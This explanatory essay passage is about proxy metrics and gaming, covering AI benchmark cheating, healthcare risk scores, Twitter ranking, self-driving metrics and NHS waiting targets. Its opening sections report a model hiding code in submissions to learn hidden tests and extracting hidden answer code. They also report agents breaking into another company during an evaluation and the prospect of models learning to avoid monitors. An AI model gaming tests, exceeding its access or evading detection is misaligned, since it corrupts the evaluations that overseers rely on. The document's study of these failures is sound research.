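METR also ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. This can happen without cheating, since tests leave out much of what a reviewer looks for.

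OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR (2026) tested it in June. Some tasks let a model submit unfinished work for feedback, and Sol hid code in these submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up, but warned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

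Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of detected exploits could therefore mean either that models have improved or that monitors are missing more exploits.

During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. In August 2026, METR reported that the agents had seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation was scored.

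### One model, three time horizons

METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*. It starts with a set of tasks, mostly software tasks, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours, or that it takes two hours to do those tasks.

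A few cheating runs can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. In November 2025, METR used another model to look for cheating in 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, although they made up less than 4% of the runs. The monitor had caught 95% of known exploits by earlier models, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would detect new kinds of exploit.

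For Sol, the choice mattered much more:

| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

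The formula shows how the estimates can differ so widely. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of four-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 22 hours. If the model succeeded on 80% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be about 171 hours. Both horizons are extrapolations, because the curve reaches 50% beyond the longest task, so a few runs on long tasks can change the result greatly.

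METR considered none of the three figures robust. Each depends on what Sol would have done without cheating, which nobody observed. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving these runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. If Sol cheated more on harder tasks, as the models in both benchmarks did, the remaining runs would also make Sol look more capable than it was.

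METR based its judgement of Sol's abilities on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is. METR read many failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks. Some tasks in the set were ambiguous, and others assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Removing those seven raised the final model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, a change nearly as large as the one from cheating. METR points out that this correction is biased, because it looked for faults only in failed runs. Successful runs may have benefited from other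 faults.

OpenAI found the same kind of fault in *SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used set of 500 problems in which a model has to repair real software. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set is faulty. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

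Passing a test is suspicious if the test rejects honest solutions. Thaman describes another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, which deliberately alters coding tests so that no honest solution can pass, and any model that passes must have exploited the test. When a test rejects correct work by mistake, a pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have cheated, but it may also have remembered the published fix or guessed an unstated requirement.

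## Metrics in healthcare, driving, news feeds and hospital targets

In hospitals, driving and news feeds, there is seldom a right answer to check a metric against, so researchers compare it with a second measure that seems closer to what people want. By contrast, a developer who doubts a benchmark result can read the model's code and check whether it works.

| Setting | What the people affected want | Metric | Second measure |
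|---|---|---|---|
| Extra care for very ill patients | Help for those who need it most | Predicted cost of care | Number of chronic illnesses |
| Twitter's news feed | Posts worth reading | Predicted engagement, such as replies | Users' own ratings |
| Tests of self-driving cars | Safe driving | Miles per disengagement | Miles per collision |
| English hospitals | Prompt and good care | Share of patients treated within a time limit | Patient surveys and checks of records |

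### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to score patients and find those who need help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested one widely used product on the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at an academic hospital.

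Patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It predicted cost well, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, white patients are more likely to seek treatment and run up bills than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

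Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each need $10,000 of care a year, but the white patient receives all of it and the Black patient receives 80%. A perfect predictor of cost would score them at $10,000 and $8,000. If the programme takes patients who score at least $10,000, a Black patient has to need $12,500 of care to qualify. A better model or more data would only reproduce this gap more exactly.

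The fault therefore lay in the choice of target, not in the learning. A designer who compared the training score with the performance metric would have seen good results on both, because both measured cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would also have accepted cost as reliable and well measured.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a remedy by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who would get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

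They also trained new models on different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. Changing the target to the number of active chronic conditions nearly doubled that share, to 26.7%.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. However, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found a similar gap. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the gap by 84% in a test on past data. Such a test doesn't show how many more Black patients went on to receive help.

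A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count may understate how ill Black patients were. The programmes are also meant for patients who would benefit most from extra care, who are not always the sickest. An insurer that runs such a programme to save money might defend total cost as the right target, although avoidable cost would suit that purpose better.

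### What holds attention and what users say they want

As of April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes. The algorithm worked by the company's own measure, because users in Twitter's internal experiments spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a feed that showed the latest tweets first.

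*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then answered questions about all of the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

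People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Milli and colleagues therefore compared each user's algorithmic feed with a feed of the latest tweets, so they could separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow. The differences below are in standard deviations, where a common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with latest tweets |
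|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| User's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| User's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement had some value as a proxy. But among political tweets, the algorithm favoured much angrier ones, which users wanted somewhat less. Users reported that the ranked feed made them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, on the theory that a platform keeps users by pleasing them.

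An obvious remedy is to rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each user's twenty or so tweets on whether the user wanted to see them (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and keeping the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's.

But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, and users saw fewer tweets from political opponents. A feed built on stated wishes could therefore do more to reinforce what people already believe. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, so Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. The tie-break also added a judgement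 about what is good for users or society that was not based on users' clicks or answers.

The simulation drew on few tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform could search a far larger pool and might find civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats. The study covers a single moment, and the ranking may already have changed whom people follow and what authors write, so the feed of latest tweets may have contained some of the ranking's effects. On the other hand, a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that their ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' political polarisation over up to three months.

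Milli and colleagues report that engagement remains the main target for ranking on real platforms. Few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, so platforms seldom learn directly what users want, but every user constantly produces clicks.

### Miles per disengagement

Serious crashes by self-driving cars are too rare to judge most companies by. The federal road safety regulator has received reports of two deaths since it began collecting data in 2021, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Like a sparse reward, such a rare event gives little basis for comparison. California instead made companies count *disengagements*, which occur when the technology fails or a test driver has to take over for safety. Dividing the distance driven by this count gives miles per disengagement.

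Miles per disengagement depends on the safety driver as well as the car. Suppose a car meets 100 awkward situations in 100,000 miles and would crash in five of them if nobody intervened. A cautious driver takes over in all 100, which gives 1,000 miles per disengagement and no collisions. A relaxed driver with the same software takes over in only 20, including three of the five dangerous ones. That gives 5,000 miles per disengagement, so the second test scores five times better despite two collisions.

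Knox and colleagues make this point and suggest reading the metric alongside miles per collision, although each metric covers only two of the eight attributes they list.

Figures from Google give a rough idea of how often a disengagement prevents a crash. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, Google listed 341 disengagements in an early report to the state. The technology had failed in 272 of them, and the driver had stepped in for safety in the other 69. By Google's own assessment, the car would otherwise have hit something in 13 cases, or about one disengagement in 26.

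One type of disengagement in Google's cars fell from one every 785 miles at the end of 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Better software or easier roads could explain the drop, and the ratio can't be used to distinguish between them.

The reports also left out a lot of driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says they excluded simulations, private roads, tests in other states and all trips under a commercial permit. Companies logged about 9 million test miles in the last reporting year, while Waymo alone drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The DMV also says the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

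California has now dropped disengagements as a metric. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others to be phased in (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must instead report system failures, hard braking, total miles and *immobilisations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. A stranded car can block an ambulance even if it hits nothing. The DMV had previously learned of such incidents only from the news and social media.

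In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV accepted the argument that counting disengagements led to overreporting of routine events with no bearing on safety. The new measures also have weaknesses. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure, so the reports may miss cases where the system worked as designed but the car was about to do something unsafe. Hard braking counts only if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A company could reduce its count by making cars look further ahead, or by making them brake just below the threshold when they should brake harder.

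The rules also let the DMV restrict a company's routes, hours or fleet. Under earlier rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

### Waiting times in English hospitals

The optimiser can also be a person. From 2001, the British government gave each health service organisation in England, known as a trust, an annual rating of up to three stars. The rating combined about 50 targets, but a few key targets, mostly about waiting, counted most. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" because the government published the ratings and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

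The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more people were using these departments. Before the ratings, some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By the end of the first year in which the eight-minute response was a key target, the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

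Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had health services similar to England's but did not publish ratings to shame poor performers. In March 2003, the share of patients on the waiting list who had waited more than a year for hospital admission was almost zero in England, 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Reported waits in the other three had generally not improved, so a UK-wide change is unlikely to explain the fall in England.

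Emergency waits improved by less than the official figures suggest. According to those figures, 96% of patients were within the four-hour limit in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, or count from an earlier point than the hospital does. But the survey figure had risen from 69% two years before, and since no hospital was rated on that survey answer, the rise is decent evidence that waits did get shorter.

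Inspectors found several ways in which trusts had met targets without doing what the targets were for:

- *Changing the record.* In a third of ambulance trusts, staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Graphs of these times had a spike just before the limit and a gap just after it.
- *Changing what counts.* Patients had to get a hospital bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours.
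- *Performing for the test.* Doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured waits.
- *Neglecting what nobody measured.* One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Nobody knows how common such practices were. Spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three and reporting errors of some kind at 19. But there was no systematic audit, even though much of the data came from the trusts being rated. Bevan and Hood conclude that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that no one can say how far gaming offset them. They don't argue that England should simply have abandoned targets, because the alternatives have also had serious problems.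 In a companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), they note that the government published its last star ratings in July 2005.

### How far managers resemble algorithms

Some of this behaviour closely matches what optimisers do in a computer. The eye hospital moved a limited resource from an unmeasured outcome to a measured one, like the robot that gives up windows to spend more hours on floors. The ambulance staff who edited response times did much the same as GenProg's candidate program, which deleted the files containing the right answers. Both the staff and the program could alter the measurement of their own results.

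The comparison fails in other respects, because GenProg had only a score, while a hospital manager knows what a waiting-time target is for and may care about it. Bevan and Hood therefore expect people to respond differently to the same target. Some managers report their own failures, as St George's hospital in London did when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results. Others try honestly to meet the target and miss it, and others game it when they have a reason and an opportunity. A frontier model that cheats even though it can predict that the user would object is closer to a manager who games the target than to GenProg.

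People also consider how the target-setter will respond to their results. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%. An algorithm that maximises a fixed reward has no reason to hold back like this. Honest managers may also start gaming targets when they see that gaming is rewarded.

The other difference is in the motives of whoever sets the score. A researcher wants to know if a simulated creature is falling over instead of walking, but a minister who has promised shorter waits has less reason to look closely at figures that show them. Bevan and Hood compare this to the Soviet Union, where the bodies that supervised factories shared the factories' interest in the figures, and so tolerated or even encouraged gaming. They suggest a similar motive may explain why nobody audited the trusts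 properly.

### When nobody holds the true score

Pan and colleagues could look up the true reward in their simulator, but researchers in these four cases could only compare one imperfect measure with another. When the two disagree, at least one misrepresents what people want, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The best reason to trust the second measure is usually that nobody was trying to raise it, and that reason no longer applies once the measure becomes a target. For instance, if a health system chose patients by their number of chronic conditions, a clinic could help its patients into the programme by recording more diagnoses.

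Researchers in the field also can't repeat the same events under different conditions. Milli and colleagues could compare two feeds for the same user on the same day, which is good evidence about what the algorithm selects. The comparison between England and the rest of the United Kingdom is weaker, because the four health services may have differed in other ways over those years. Researchers couldn't strengthen the optimiser step by step in either case to find the point at which more pressure began to do harm.

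Even with perfect measurement, people would still disagree about whose wishes count. If Twitter's owners wanted people to spend more time on the platform, the ranking algorithm served them well, and calling it misspecified means taking the users' side. Users also disagree with each other, and some wanted to see more attacks on their opponents than those opponents would have liked. A survey can measure how far a feed departs from what each group wants, but someone still has to choose how to weight those wishes in a single objective.
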